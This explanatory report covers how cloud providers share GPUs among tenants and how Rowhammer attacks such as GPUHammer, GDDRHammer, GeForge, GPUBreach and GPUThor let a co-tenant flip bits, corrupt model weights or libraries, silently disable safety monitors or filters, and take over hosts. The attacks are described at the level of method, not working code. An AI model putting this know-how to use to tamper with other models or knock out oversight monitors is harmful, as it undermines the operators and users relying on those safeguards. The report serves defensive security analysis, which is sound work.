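# Shared cloud accelerators and the integrity of the AI models that run on them

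## What does it mean for tenants to share an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators in commercial data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of those. Many organisations rent GPUs from a cloud provider instead of buying them, and the provider may put several customers on the same chip, server or network. Each of these customers is a tenant, and so is a team within a company or a single workload that should be kept separate from the others. Tenants on the same equipment are called co-tenants.

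Providers share GPUs because the chips are large and many jobs are small. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 GB of memory for NVIDIA's V100 and 192 GB for its B200, three generations later. Speech-recognition and text-to-speech models often hold an entire GPU but use only a fraction of its memory, according to NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*.

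Sharing saves money, but it might also let one tenant change what another tenant's model computes. This matters most for safety-critical models, which are those whose wrong output could cause serious harm or that other AI systems depend on for their safety.

### From storage to the user

A model is stored as a set of files, the largest of which hold its weights, the numbers that training produced. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts current large language models at tens to hundreds of billions of weights. To start the model, a server copies the weights over the network from remote storage into the memory of the host, the machine that contains the GPUs. The weights then cross an internal link, PCIe, into the GPU's memory. This startup can take tens of seconds to minutes, so operators prefer to leave a loaded model in place. An altered copy in GPU memory can therefore affect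 every request it serves until somebody reloads the model.

Besides its weights, a model needs code to run: the serving software, the mathematical libraries and the small programs that run on the GPU itself. If this code is wrong, the model can fail even when its weights are intact. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed a single branch instruction of an NVIDIA library in GPU memory, and the accuracy of the models that depended on it fell from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weight files would not have detected the change.

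The input comes next, and it usually includes the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's request. As the model processes this text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new word. Noor and colleagues note that the cache can reach tens of gigabytes for long conversations. Some services move it between machines because one group of GPUs processes the prompt and another generates the reply. If the cache changes on the way, the model answers something the user did not ask. The output then passes back through the host and the network, where an intruder could rewrite it without touching the model.

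Workstation GPUs use GDDR, ordinary memory chips mounted around the processor, while most data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the processor's own package. Some data-centre GPUs use GDDR too. NVIDIA fits the same 96 GB of GDDR7 to the workstation and server editions of its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, and its *Where AI and Graphics Converge* presents the server edition as a data-centre GPU that can be split among up to four workloads. The kind of memory matters for Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid reading of one row of memory changes bits in neighbouring rows. When Lin and colleagues wrote, researchers had demonstrated it on GPUs with GDDR6 but not on those with HBM. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can repair or detect small errors, offers some protection. On GDDR cards it reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by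 6%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on some GPU models.

Several layers of software and hardware keep tenants apart. The driver, the host program that controls the GPU, runs with the operating system's full privileges. It gives each program its own page tables, which translate the addresses the program uses into physical memory locations. A program normally has no address that leads to another program's data. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the page tables are also stored in GPU memory, so their integrity depends on the same chips that hold the tenants' data.

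A container packages a program with the libraries it needs but uses the host's operating system, and therefore the host's driver. A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the real machine among the VMs. Breaking out of a container is therefore a different problem from breaking out of a VM.

A GPU can read and write host memory without going through the host's processor, and the IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of that memory it can reach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes attacks that alter bits in GPU memory to gain full control of the host. These attacks work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in the host's firmware settings. NVIDIA requires operators to turn it on for virtual GPUs of its Ampere generation or later. Even then, the IOMMU limits where a GPU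 can write but not what it writes. Lin and colleagues took over a host with the IOMMU on by corrupting driver data that the GPU had permission to change.

### The degrees of sharing

Tenants share the most when many users send requests to one model server. The users share the process, the weights and the memory, and the server commonly processes their requests together in one batch. Only the server's software keeps one user's text out of another's reply. Noor and colleagues describe systems that reuse cached results between users with similar prompts, and others that serve thousands of customers' adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a common base model. However, these users only send text and do not run their own code on the GPU, so they have fewer means of attack than tenants who do.

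Under time-slicing, tenants run their own code, and their programs take turns on the whole GPU. Schieffer and colleagues explain that two programs never compute at the same moment, though their data transfers may overlap. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about what else separates them. *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide to using GPUs with Kubernetes, the widely used software that assigns containers to servers, warns of "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas". NVIDIA's glossary, however, says that every GPU program has a distinct address space and fault isolation. The most likely reading is that a neighbour cannot address a tenant's data but can use up the memory the tenant needs.

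NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs compute at once by gathering their work into one shared context, the bundle of memory and settings that normally belongs to a single program. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fatal error in one program can destroy the shared context and end all the others. The programs keep separate address spaces, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that killing one in mid-computation may cause "hangs, unexpected failures, or corruptions" for its neighbours. According to the same guide, MPS is restricted to one user account by default, and the mode for several accounts drops the isolation between them. Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. Liu and colleagues note that driver release r610 has since added fault isolation between fixed partitions,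 with some loss of flexibility.

A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each VM what looks like its own card. Manager software on the hypervisor divides the physical GPU, and each VM runs its own guest driver. NVIDIA reserves a fixed portion of GPU memory for each vGPU for as long as the vGPU exists. The VMs may still take turns using the same computing units. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement for "non-strict isolation requirements", although it describes the memory and fault isolation as strong.

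Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into up to seven partitions. The H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the computing, and 96 GB of memory. Its smallest partition had 16 of those units and about 11 GB. Each partition also has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so that, in NVIDIA's words, "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

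MIG partitions can still affect one another's timing. They share one power budget, and Schieffer and colleagues found that they slow one another down when the chip throttles itself to stay within it. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues found that certain memory operations in one partition change how long reads take in another, enough for an attacker to infer a neighbour's pattern of work. Neither effect alters a neighbour's data. MIG also partitions only the hardware, not the driver. *PAGE404* (2026) points out that tenants in containers use the same driver even when each has a private partition. An operator can give each tenant a guest driver by assigning each partition to its own VM, but all tenants still share the manager software beneath.

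Microsoft describes the traditional arrangement in its Azure cloud as assigning a whole GPU inside a VM to one workload. Tenants then don't share an accelerator, but they may still share a host. On NVIDIA's large HGX servers, VMs can take one, two, four or eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software configures the switch that connects them. A tenant who rents whole hosts shares only the network, storage and the provider's management systems with other customers. Partition keys and network processors can limit that contact further. A dedicated cluster also keeps other customers, though not the provider, off the internal network.

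| Degree of sharing | What strangers have in common | What a tenant has to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Users of one model server | Serving process, weights, GPU memory, often the same batch | Its own requests and replies |
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU in turns, its memory chips, the driver, the host | An address space |
| Multi-Process Service | Computing units, caches, memory bandwidth, GPU context, driver, host | An address space; a capped share of computing units if the operator sets one |
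| Virtual GPU (time-sliced) | Computing units in turns, memory chips, vGPU manager, hypervisor, host | A fixed portion of GPU memory, a VM, a guest driver |
| MIG partition | Power budget, physical chip, host; the driver too, if tenants use containers | Computing units, cache banks, memory controllers |
| Whole GPU in a shared host | Host processor and memory, hypervisor, internal links, network | The GPU and its memory |
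| Whole host on a shared network | Network, storage, provider's management systems | The server and all its GPUs |
| Dedicated cluster | Provider's staff, management systems and building | Servers and the network between them |

The rows do not form a strict ranking. For example, a vGPU can occupy a complete MIG partition, which combines the protections of both. Stronger separation does not always reduce speed, either. In a test with a voice system, NVIDIA measured about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing. MIG is less flexible, though, because it offers only a few fixed sizes, and Liu and colleagues point out that jobs that fit none of them leave capacity unused.

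### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties that a shared system may lose: confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a model's weights, code, inputs and outputs, and the timing leak between MIG partitions breaches it. Availability means that the model runs when somebody needs it, which a crash that spreads through MPS prevents. Integrity means that the weights, code, inputs and outputs are what their owner intended. A changed weight is a loss of integrity, which can be the hardest of the three losses to notice because the model still produces outputs.

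A loss of integrity can lead to a loss of confidentiality. Lin and colleagues altered bits in the page tables of an RTX A6000, a GDDR6 card, with ECC off. Those tables control who can access which memory, so the changes let an ordinary program read data belonging to others, including cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. The same access also led to control of the host.

A breach of confidentiality can also lead to a breach of integrity. If an attacker steals the key that an operator uses to sign model files, the attacker can sign an altered model and the operator's systems will accept it. An outage can also undermine the integrity of a larger system. If a filter model crashes and the operator has configured the service to continue without it, the service releases outputs that its owner meant to block, even though nobody has changed any weights. Attacks that only leak data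 or cause crashes therefore still deserve attention when considering integrity, though less than attacks that change memory directly.

### Which models, and which tenants?

Safety-critical models fall into three classes, and the consequences of an alteration differ between them.

Some models are used in settings such as medicine or vehicles, where a single wrong dose or missed obstacle can injure someone before anyone has looked at the output. But these models usually have a narrow task, so their owners can test them regularly against cases with known answers.

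Other models serve as monitors or filters, which read another model's inputs, outputs or actions and block or report the dangerous ones. Altering a monitor removes a safeguard but does no harm by itself. The monitor's owner may not notice the change, because a monitor that misses everything logs no alerts, just like one with nothing to report.

The most capable general-purpose models are a separate class because the same weights may be used to answer millions of people's questions, write software and operate other programs. No list of correct answers covers all these uses, so ordinary tests could miss a small or selective change to the model.

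A model's size affects how it is likely to share hardware. Schieffer and colleagues ran a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter, in the smallest partition of their H100. At the same precision, a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 400 GB for its weights, more than twice the memory of a B200. The largest models therefore occupy many whole GPUs and are exposed to other tenants mainly through shared hosts and networks. A small monitor or medical speech model is a natural candidate for a fraction of a GPU, next to another tenant's program, so the models that operators are most tempted to pack together include some whose failure would matter a great deal.

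Even an honest co-tenant can run hostile code without knowing it. Researchers install packages and run code that they found online or that an AI system wrote for them, and they rarely read all of it. If one package is hostile, whoever wrote it gains whatever access the researchers have. That access can be enough for an attack, since those in *GPUBreach* and *PAGE404* start from an ordinary program without administrator rights. The same risk exists inside a single company, where an experimental job may share an accelerator with a production model.

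Tenants can also disrupt each other by accident. A program that reads past the end of its own data can cause a memory-access fault, and under MPS that fault may stop every other program on the chip. Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 2.1 million hours of H100 use in which memory-access faults made up 94% of all GPU faults.

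## What separation do cloud providers sell?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the three largest cloud providers, rent out GPUs inside virtual machines (VMs). In most of their products, a VM gets one or more whole GPUs by pass-through, so the tenant's own driver controls the chip directly. Google uses pass-through for most workloads, and its *About GPU instances* describes it as "direct control over GPUs and their memory". AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* describes the same arrangement for whole GPUs in the G6 family. For Azure, an answer in Microsoft Learn's *Need full CUDA support (for vLLM, PyTorch, tensor ops, etc.)* directs customers who want an undivided GPU to the NC and ND series.

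A tenant with a pass-through GPU may still share its host with strangers, and all three providers also sell fractions of a GPU.

### Fractions of a GPU

Microsoft introduced a partitioned-GPU VM in 2019, which it describes as the first in any cloud. Its NVads A10 v5 series now starts at one-sixth of an NVIDIA A10. AWS followed in July 2025 with G6f instances, which offer as little as one-eighth of an NVIDIA L4, with 3 GB of memory (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). Google's fractional VMs became generally available in 2026, with a half, a quarter or an eighth of an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (Strzelczyk, *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!*).

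In *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5*, Microsoft promises "a strong, hardware-backed security boundary" between VMs on the same A10. The boundary uses SR-IOV, a hardware standard that lets one physical device appear to VMs as several. Microsoft says each partition then "only has access to its own resources". InfoQ's *Microsoft Adds DRA-Backed NVIDIA vGPU Support to AKS* (2026) reports that the hypervisor sets the limits on memory and capacity. AWS's announcement covers sizes, prices and uses but not isolation.

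These products are virtual GPUs, and some of the cards they run on cannot use MIG to separate them more strongly. AWS's *Manage NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* lists the GPUs that support MIG, and neither the A10 nor the L4 is on the list. The RTX PRO 6000 allows at most four MIG partitions, so when Google puts eight VMs on one card, at least some of them must take turns on the same hardware. The A10 and L4 also use GDDR6 memory, and researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on some GPUs with this type of memory.

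### Whole hosts

A customer can often pay to keep other customers' VMs off its physical host. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes two ways to do this, Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts, both of which limit a host to one customer's VMs at any given time.

But the option is not available for every GPU. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition, lists Dedicated Hosts as unavailable for the fractional G6f family and for the P5 and P6 families, which contain H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs. The table does not cover Dedicated Instances. It lists bare metal, which means renting a whole server with no provider software between the tenant and the machine, for only two GPU families, both with older cards. DataCenterNews reports that AWS will add a bare-metal version of its newer G7 family.

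The lack of Dedicated Hosts matters little to a customer who rents the largest P5 VM, because a server normally has only the eight H100s that this VM uses. It matters more for the smallest P5 VM, which AWS introduced in *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025). That VM has one H100 and 256 GiB of host memory, an eighth of what the largest has. This suggests that up to eight customers could share a host, though AWS does not disclose who uses the other seven GPUs.

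Google Cloud calls its reserved hosts sole-tenant nodes. It does not allow G4 VMs on them, whether they use whole GPUs or a fraction of one. It offers the A4X Max, which uses NVIDIA's GB300 chips, only as bare metal.

Microsoft offers VM sizes that always occupy a server alone, but its *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* lists no GPU sizes among them. Microsoft also rents out whole servers as Azure Dedicated Hosts. It guarantees that no other customer's VMs will run on them, but they "share the same network and underlying storage infrastructure" as ordinary hosts.

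| Provider | Smallest fraction of a GPU | Whole GPUs in a VM | Whole hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One-eighth of an L4 (G6f) | P families and most G families | Dedicated Hosts for P4d and most G families, not for G6f, P5 or P6; bare metal for G4dn and G5g |
| Google Cloud | One-eighth of an RTX PRO 6000 (G4) | Most GPU machine types | Bare metal for A4X Max; no sole-tenant nodes for G4 |
| Microsoft Azure | One-sixth of an A10 (NVads A10 v5) | NC and ND series | Azure Dedicated Host; no GPU among the isolated VM sizes |

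A customer who rents an eighth of a GPU from AWS or Google cannot move the same product to a Dedicated Host or a sole-tenant node. The customer has to rent a larger VM to avoid sharing the chip with other customers.

### Sharing inside one customer's cluster

The providers' Kubernetes guides present MIG, time-slicing and MPS as ways for a customer to divide GPUs it has already rented. Kubernetes normally gives a whole GPU to a single container, which Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* calls inefficient and potentially costly. A customer that divides a GPU chooses which of its containers share the chip, and the provider's VM still separates those containers from other customers.

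Google and AWS describe the same NVIDIA features differently. For MIG, Google promises "hardware isolation between the workloads", and AWS goes further and says a workload in one partition "cannot affect a workload on another". AWS's wording is too strong, since Schieffer et al. and Gu et al. measured effects on a neighbouring workload's speed and timing.

Google and AWS disagree about time-slicing in much the same way as NVIDIA's own documents do. Google says time-slicing isolates address spaces, performance and errors in software, but warns that there is "no memory limit enforcement". AWS writes that time-slicing "does not offer memory or compute isolation". For MPS, Google promises only resource limits, and it recommends the feature for programs that can tolerate weak memory protection and error containment.

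Google also recommends combining these methods, for example by time-slicing a MIG partition among several containers. The hardware then isolates those containers as a group from other partitions, but only software separates them from each other.

This is safe enough if all the containers belong to people who trust one another. But the customer may run a service for others. AWS recommends MIG for "multi-tenant inference", and a company that follows this advice may put its own clients on neighbouring partitions. Those clients are strangers to one another, though AWS sees only one customer. Some neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, also supply resellers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report seeing such "tenants of tenants" on one provider's monitoring system. Someone who rents from a reseller needs to know how both the reseller and the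 neocloud separate their customers.

TeckNexus also describes Google's Cloud Run, which rents RTX PRO 6000 GPUs by use. In serverless products like this, the customer supplies a container and the provider chooses the machine, so the customer cannot directly choose which other customers share it.

### How AWS's Nitro System separates tenants

Nitro is the hardware and software beneath every AWS server VM introduced since early 2018. AWS (2024) divides it into the Nitro Cards, the Nitro Security Chip and the Nitro Hypervisor. Tenants' VMs run on the server's main board. The Nitro Cards are small separate computers in the same case, with their own processors and firmware, that handle the network, storage and management.

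AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes what happens when a server starts. The main card, the Nitro Controller, checks its own firmware in stages. If it detects a change, it does not decrypt the data needed to continue, and the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, the Security Chip keeps the main board's processors from starting until the Controller has also checked the board's firmware. The Controller then loads a signed copy of the hypervisor onto the main board.

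When a customer orders a VM with one GPU, AWS's management system sends an authenticated command to the Controller, which instructs the hypervisor to set aside processor cores and host memory. These belong to that VM for as long as it runs, except in AWS's "burstable" VMs, which share processor time to reduce the price. Even burstable VMs never run on the same core at the same time. This closes off many side channels, which leak information through timing or resource use, because most known attacks on processors rely on shared cores. Some VM sizes do share the processor's last-level cache, a larger store that serves several cores.

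The hypervisor next assigns the GPU to the VM, which then uses it over a pass-through connection, AWS explains. Network and storage data goes through the Nitro Cards instead. The cards encrypt stored data and, on newer hosts, traffic between VMs. Neither AWS staff nor programs on the main processors can read the keys. AWS also states that its operators have no way to access data that customers send to a GPU.

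The hypervisor contains no network software, general-purpose file system or device drivers, and nobody can log in to it. AWS argues that an intruder who found a flaw in it would have few tools for going further.

When a customer rents a bare-metal server, AWS runs no hypervisor on it, and the customer controls the main processors completely. The Security Chip stops those processors from rewriting the server's firmware. Without that protection, one customer could leave altered firmware behind for the next, even though the two never used the server at the same time.

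AWS documents much more about the separation of host processors and memory than about the separation of GPUs, and it discusses side channels only for processors. Its 2024 design paper predates the G6f family. Virtual GPUs normally need NVIDIA's manager software on the hypervisor, and the paper does not explain where that software would run in a system whose hypervisor has no device drivers. Reserving host memory for one VM also does not protect GPU memory that several VMs share.

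AWS has also proved mathematically that one component of the hypervisor works as intended. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this component, which controls all access to a VM's memory, processor state and devices. The proofs show that no unauthorised party can read or change a VM's private data, and they cover the operations that start, run and stop a VM. They assume that the hardware works correctly, and a Rowhammer fault would violate that assumption. The component is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, which none of the GPU families in AWS's specifications use.

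### What neoclouds put between tenants

Practice varies more among neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested clusters from 25 neoclouds between April and July 2026. They report that most providers give a customer dedicated servers with full administrator rights, so the provider still has to separate customers from one another on the network and in storage.

Other neoclouds put several customers on one server. Some separate them only with containers, which Nanos and colleagues found much less secure than containers inside VMs. Others use VMs alone, which the researchers consider less serious but still risky, because a single flaw could expose one tenant to another. Some providers also run one set of Kubernetes management software for all their customers. In the worst case, the researchers could run code in another tenant's environment, which they tested with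 a second account of their own.

Customers of the same neocloud may therefore buy different degrees of separation, and a buyer can't tell from the phrase "GPU cloud" which one it will get. A contract would have to specify whether the GPU, the host or the cluster is dedicated. It would also have to cover what the provider does to a server between customers, because Nanos and colleagues found that some providers pass machines on without reinstalling everything.

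### Where do safety-critical models run?

The largest training runs already use dedicated hosts, and usually dedicated clusters. Nanos and colleagues write that "frontier labs take bare metal clusters" from neoclouds, generally give the operator only read-only access, and insist on zero-trust policies, under which a system checks every request and does not trust a user or machine merely for being inside the network. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds. They give no count of clusters or contracts, but SemiAnalysis interviews both providers and their customers. Their account also fits how providers sell their largest machines, such as Google's A4X Max, which Google recommends for training and serving large models. Model size is a reason for the arrangement as well as security, since a model that fills whole servers leaves no part of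 them for anyone else to rent.

Many other organisations use frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. They rent no hardware and only send requests to a model that the service runs.

The customer does not normally choose the machines behind these services. Google Cloud offers its G4 GPUs for inference and training on Vertex AI, and it also sells fractions of G4 GPUs to other customers. The largest fraction, half a card, has 48 GB of memory, far too little for a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights. Other workloads could still use the same hosts or network as such a model.

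The risk is clearer for inference services on rented neocloud hardware. Nanos and colleagues found a prominent inference provider among their co-tenants on one badly configured cluster. The provider served open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the public through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Its co-tenants could run code on the same infrastructure, while its users could only send text.

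Small safety classifiers could run on dedicated or shared hardware. A frontier developer probably runs the classifiers that screen its model's inputs and outputs on its own dedicated cluster, since every request has to pass through both the classifiers and the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may instead rent a small GPU for its filter. At one byte per weight, a classifier with a billion weights needs about 1 GB, so it would fit easily in the 3 GB that AWS offers with an eighth of an L4. One with 8 billion weights would fit in half an L4 or an eighth of an RTX PRO 6000, each of which has 12 GB.

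AWS markets its fractional GPUs for inference jobs too small to fill an L4, a description that fits such a filter well. It also markets them for game streaming, remote workstations and research, and the filter's owner would have no control over which of these ran beside it.

Hospital and industrial models fit the same products. AWS advertises the G6 family for image analysis and speech recognition, and Google recommends its G series for inference on a single host. According to InfoQ, shared virtual GPUs on Azure's Kubernetes service are a practical way to run production workloads, especially for large deployments in "regulated or cost-sensitive industries". A hospital could also rent a whole H100 and use MIG to divide it among its own models. It would then choose every program that runs on the chip, unlike a hospital that rents only a fraction of the chip.

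There appears to be no public figure for how much GPU capacity unrelated customers share. The providers' documents list the fractions of a GPU for sale, but not how many customers buy them or what they run. A medical model or a safety filter could therefore run beside another customer's program on a major cloud, but the documents don't show how often this happens.

### Why share at all?

The usual reason for sharing a GPU is cost. nOps' *GPU Sharing in Kubernetes* puts typical GPU utilisation at around 30–50%. At that rate, a customer pays for two to just over three hours of GPU time for every hour it uses. nOps claims sharing can cut infrastructure costs by half or more. The company sells cost-saving software and shows no data for either figure, so they are rough estimates at best. Nanos and colleagues, who could see live usage at one provider, also noticed many idle GPUs but give no percentage.

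A GPU with low utilisation may still have no room for another tenant. Noor and colleagues note that a service can run out of memory while much of the chip's computing power sits unused, or the reverse. A second model can use the idle computing power only if it fits in the remaining memory.

Strzelczyk argues for renting out fractions of a GPU from the customer's side. Google's smallest VM with a whole G4 GPU comes with 48 processor cores, 180 GB of host memory and 96 GB of GPU memory, more than most professional users of graphics software need. If eight customers share the card, each pays for a smaller machine and Google can sell capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The owner of a small medical model or safety filter can save money in the same way, and would lose that saving by insisting on a whole GPU. Sharing saves nothing for a frontier model that already fills its servers.

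## Can a co-tenant change the contents of GPU memory?

A co-tenant can change the contents of GPU memory on some cards. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five attacks in which an ordinary program changes GPU memory it has no permission to write to. The attacks worked on five models of NVIDIA workstation or desktop card, all with GDDR6 memory. Error-correcting code (ECC) was off in nearly all the tests. None of the attacks worked on a card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in the data-centre GPUs that run the largest AI models.

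### How Rowhammer works

All five attacks use Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. To read anything, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it. Each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. Charge also drains on its own, so the chip refreshes every row on a schedule, at least once every 32 milliseconds for GDDR6. A program that activates a row often enough between two refreshes can drain enough charge from a neighbouring cell to change its bit.

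The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as chips have become denser. DDR3 memory needed about 139,000, and some DDR4 chips needed about 10,000. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues measured a typical threshold of about 11,000 on 16 graphics cards with GDDR6 memory.

Page tables don't prevent this, because the attacker reads only its own data, and page tables allow those reads. The reads corrupt the adjacent row of memory, which may hold another tenant's weights or code, or the page tables themselves.

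Memory makers have added a defence called target row refresh. The chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and all five attacks bypassed it.

### Why ECC repairs one flipped bit but not three

The ECC on NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. The simplest code that can do this stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, the memory reads 0001 and restores 0000, because three copies agree. If two copies flip, it reads 0011, which could have come from either value, so it can only report an error. If three copies flip, it reads 0111, and the same majority rule produces 1111, so the memory turns the 0 into a 1 and records a successful repair.

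Real error-correcting codes use far less space than four copies of the data. NVIDIA does not publish its code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from tests that the RTX A6000 adds 8 check bits to every 128 bits (16 bytes) of data. The check bits show the position of a single wrong bit, but three wrong bits can produce the same pattern as one wrong bit somewhere else. The memory then flips a correct bit, leaving four wrong bits instead of three.

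A single flip doesn't affect the program. A double flip is an uncorrectable error, and the GPU stops the programs running on it. A triple flip can cause silent data corruption, which is wrong data that no hardware check reports.

The flips must also fall within the same 16 bytes. If a thousand flips are scattered across a gigabyte, error correction can easily repair each one. An attack therefore has to produce a very large number of flips before two or three are likely to land in the same 16 bytes, and the first attacks on GPUs produced far fewer.

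### GPUHammer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. They used one RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that some cloud providers also rent out, and turned ECC off. Their attacker has no administrator rights but can run code on a GPU that it time-shares with the victim.

The researchers hammered four of the card's memory banks, the separate blocks into which a chip divides its rows, and found eight bit flips. Hu and colleagues estimate that this took roughly 30 hours.

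Even so few flips could ruin a model, because flipping the right bit can make one weight enormously larger. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. All five ended below 1% accuracy, according to the GPUHammer attack's website. This is the most direct evidence that one tenant can damage another's model, since the attack requires neither a software flaw nor control of the machine. But the attacker could flip only the few bits that happened to be weak, and could not read the victim's data or take over the host.

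NVIDIA responded on 9 July 2025 with a security notice, which said that system-level ECC "was not enabled" on the tested card (IUCC, *Nvidia warns its GPUs*) and advised customers to turn it on (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*). Enabling ECC was enough to stop GPUHammer, but the University of Toronto warned in its account of the research that a future attack with more bit flips might get past ECC.

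### Three attacks in spring 2026

GPUHammer left open whether the researchers had tested an unusually weak card. Hu and colleagues, a separate team, tested 17 RTX A6000 cards and 8 cards of its successor, the RTX 6000 Ada. They found bit flips on 16 of the 17 older cards and on none of the newer ones. They also ran GPUHammer's original method on the 16 vulnerable cards, and it produced flips on every one. The fault is therefore common in the RTX A6000.

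In a six-hour test with the team's improved method, the 16 cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte but ranged from 233 to 4,051. A more thorough test of four banks on a single card gave 758, the figure that later papers usually cite.

Besides damaging a model, GDDRHammer flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which gave the attacker's program access to all GPU memory and then to all host memory. This took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. The attack assumes that the attacker can run ordinary programs on both the host and the GPU, and that ECC and the IOMMU are both off.

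Wan, Guo and colleagues independently reached the same result in *GeForge* by altering a higher level of the page tables. They found 1,171 bit flips on their main target, the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on a second card, which Tom's Hardware identifies as an RTX A6000. The attack reaches host memory only if the IOMMU is disabled, so Tom's Hardware is misleading when it writes that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled".

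The third attack, GPUBreach, did not need that condition. Lin and colleagues used one RTX A6000 with ECC off but the IOMMU on. They considered both a single-user workstation and a server where containers from different users share the GPU. As in the other two attacks, they altered page tables to get access to all GPU memory.

That access also let them make the one-instruction change to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library that ruined all five image models they tested. The part of the library they examined contains more than 5,000 branch instructions, the points where a program chooses between two paths. Most hardly matter. In a thousand random attempts over 24 hours, they found no single change that ruined every model, but a systematic search found one in less than two hours. The models' running time changed by less than 7%, so an owner who watches only for crashes or slowdowns would see nothing unusual.

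The attack reaches the host through driver data that the IOMMU must let the GPU change. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses such data without checking it. They altered the data to gain root access (full administrator control) on the host.

This second half of the attack does not depend on a particular card. It worked across a wide range of driver versions. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where the researchers simulated the bit flips because they could not produce them. NVIDIA could block this half of the attack with a driver that checks what the GPU sends it, but that would protect only the host. A tenant who controls the page tables could still change another tenant's model.

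### How many bits flip?

Lin and colleagues compare the five attacks in *GPUThor* by the number of flips per gigabyte of memory, with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
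| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

These figures come from different individual cards, so small differences mean little. Hu and colleagues' cards varied enough that GeForge's 18 and GPUHammer's 16 are effectively the same. The most widely quoted number, GPUThor's "23,500 times" more flips than GPUHammer, compares an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,000-fold.

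That is still far more than the variation between cards could explain. It also puts these GPUs close to ordinary computer memory, where the best-known attack on DDR4 produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

### What GPUThor showed about ECC

GPUThor gets its extra bit flips by hammering the same rows harder. As a result, with ECC off on the A6000, an attack like GPUBreach takes about a minute to find a usable flip and take over the host, compared with almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method.

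The larger question was whether so many flips would overwhelm ECC, and press accounts have mixed up two sets of tests on this. In the first set, Lin and colleagues tested all four GPU models with ECC off and counted how many flips fell close enough together to defeat it. They found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips, with 306 of the doubles and both triples on the A5000. Because ECC was off, these counts only predict what it would face.

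The second set, with ECC on, used only one card, an A6000 that the researchers owned. They rented the other three models from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore overstates the result by reporting a takeover with ECC enabled on four cards. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) wrongly presents the two triple flips as having occurred with ECC on.

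On that A6000, the researchers hammered four banks for about a day each. They recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error.

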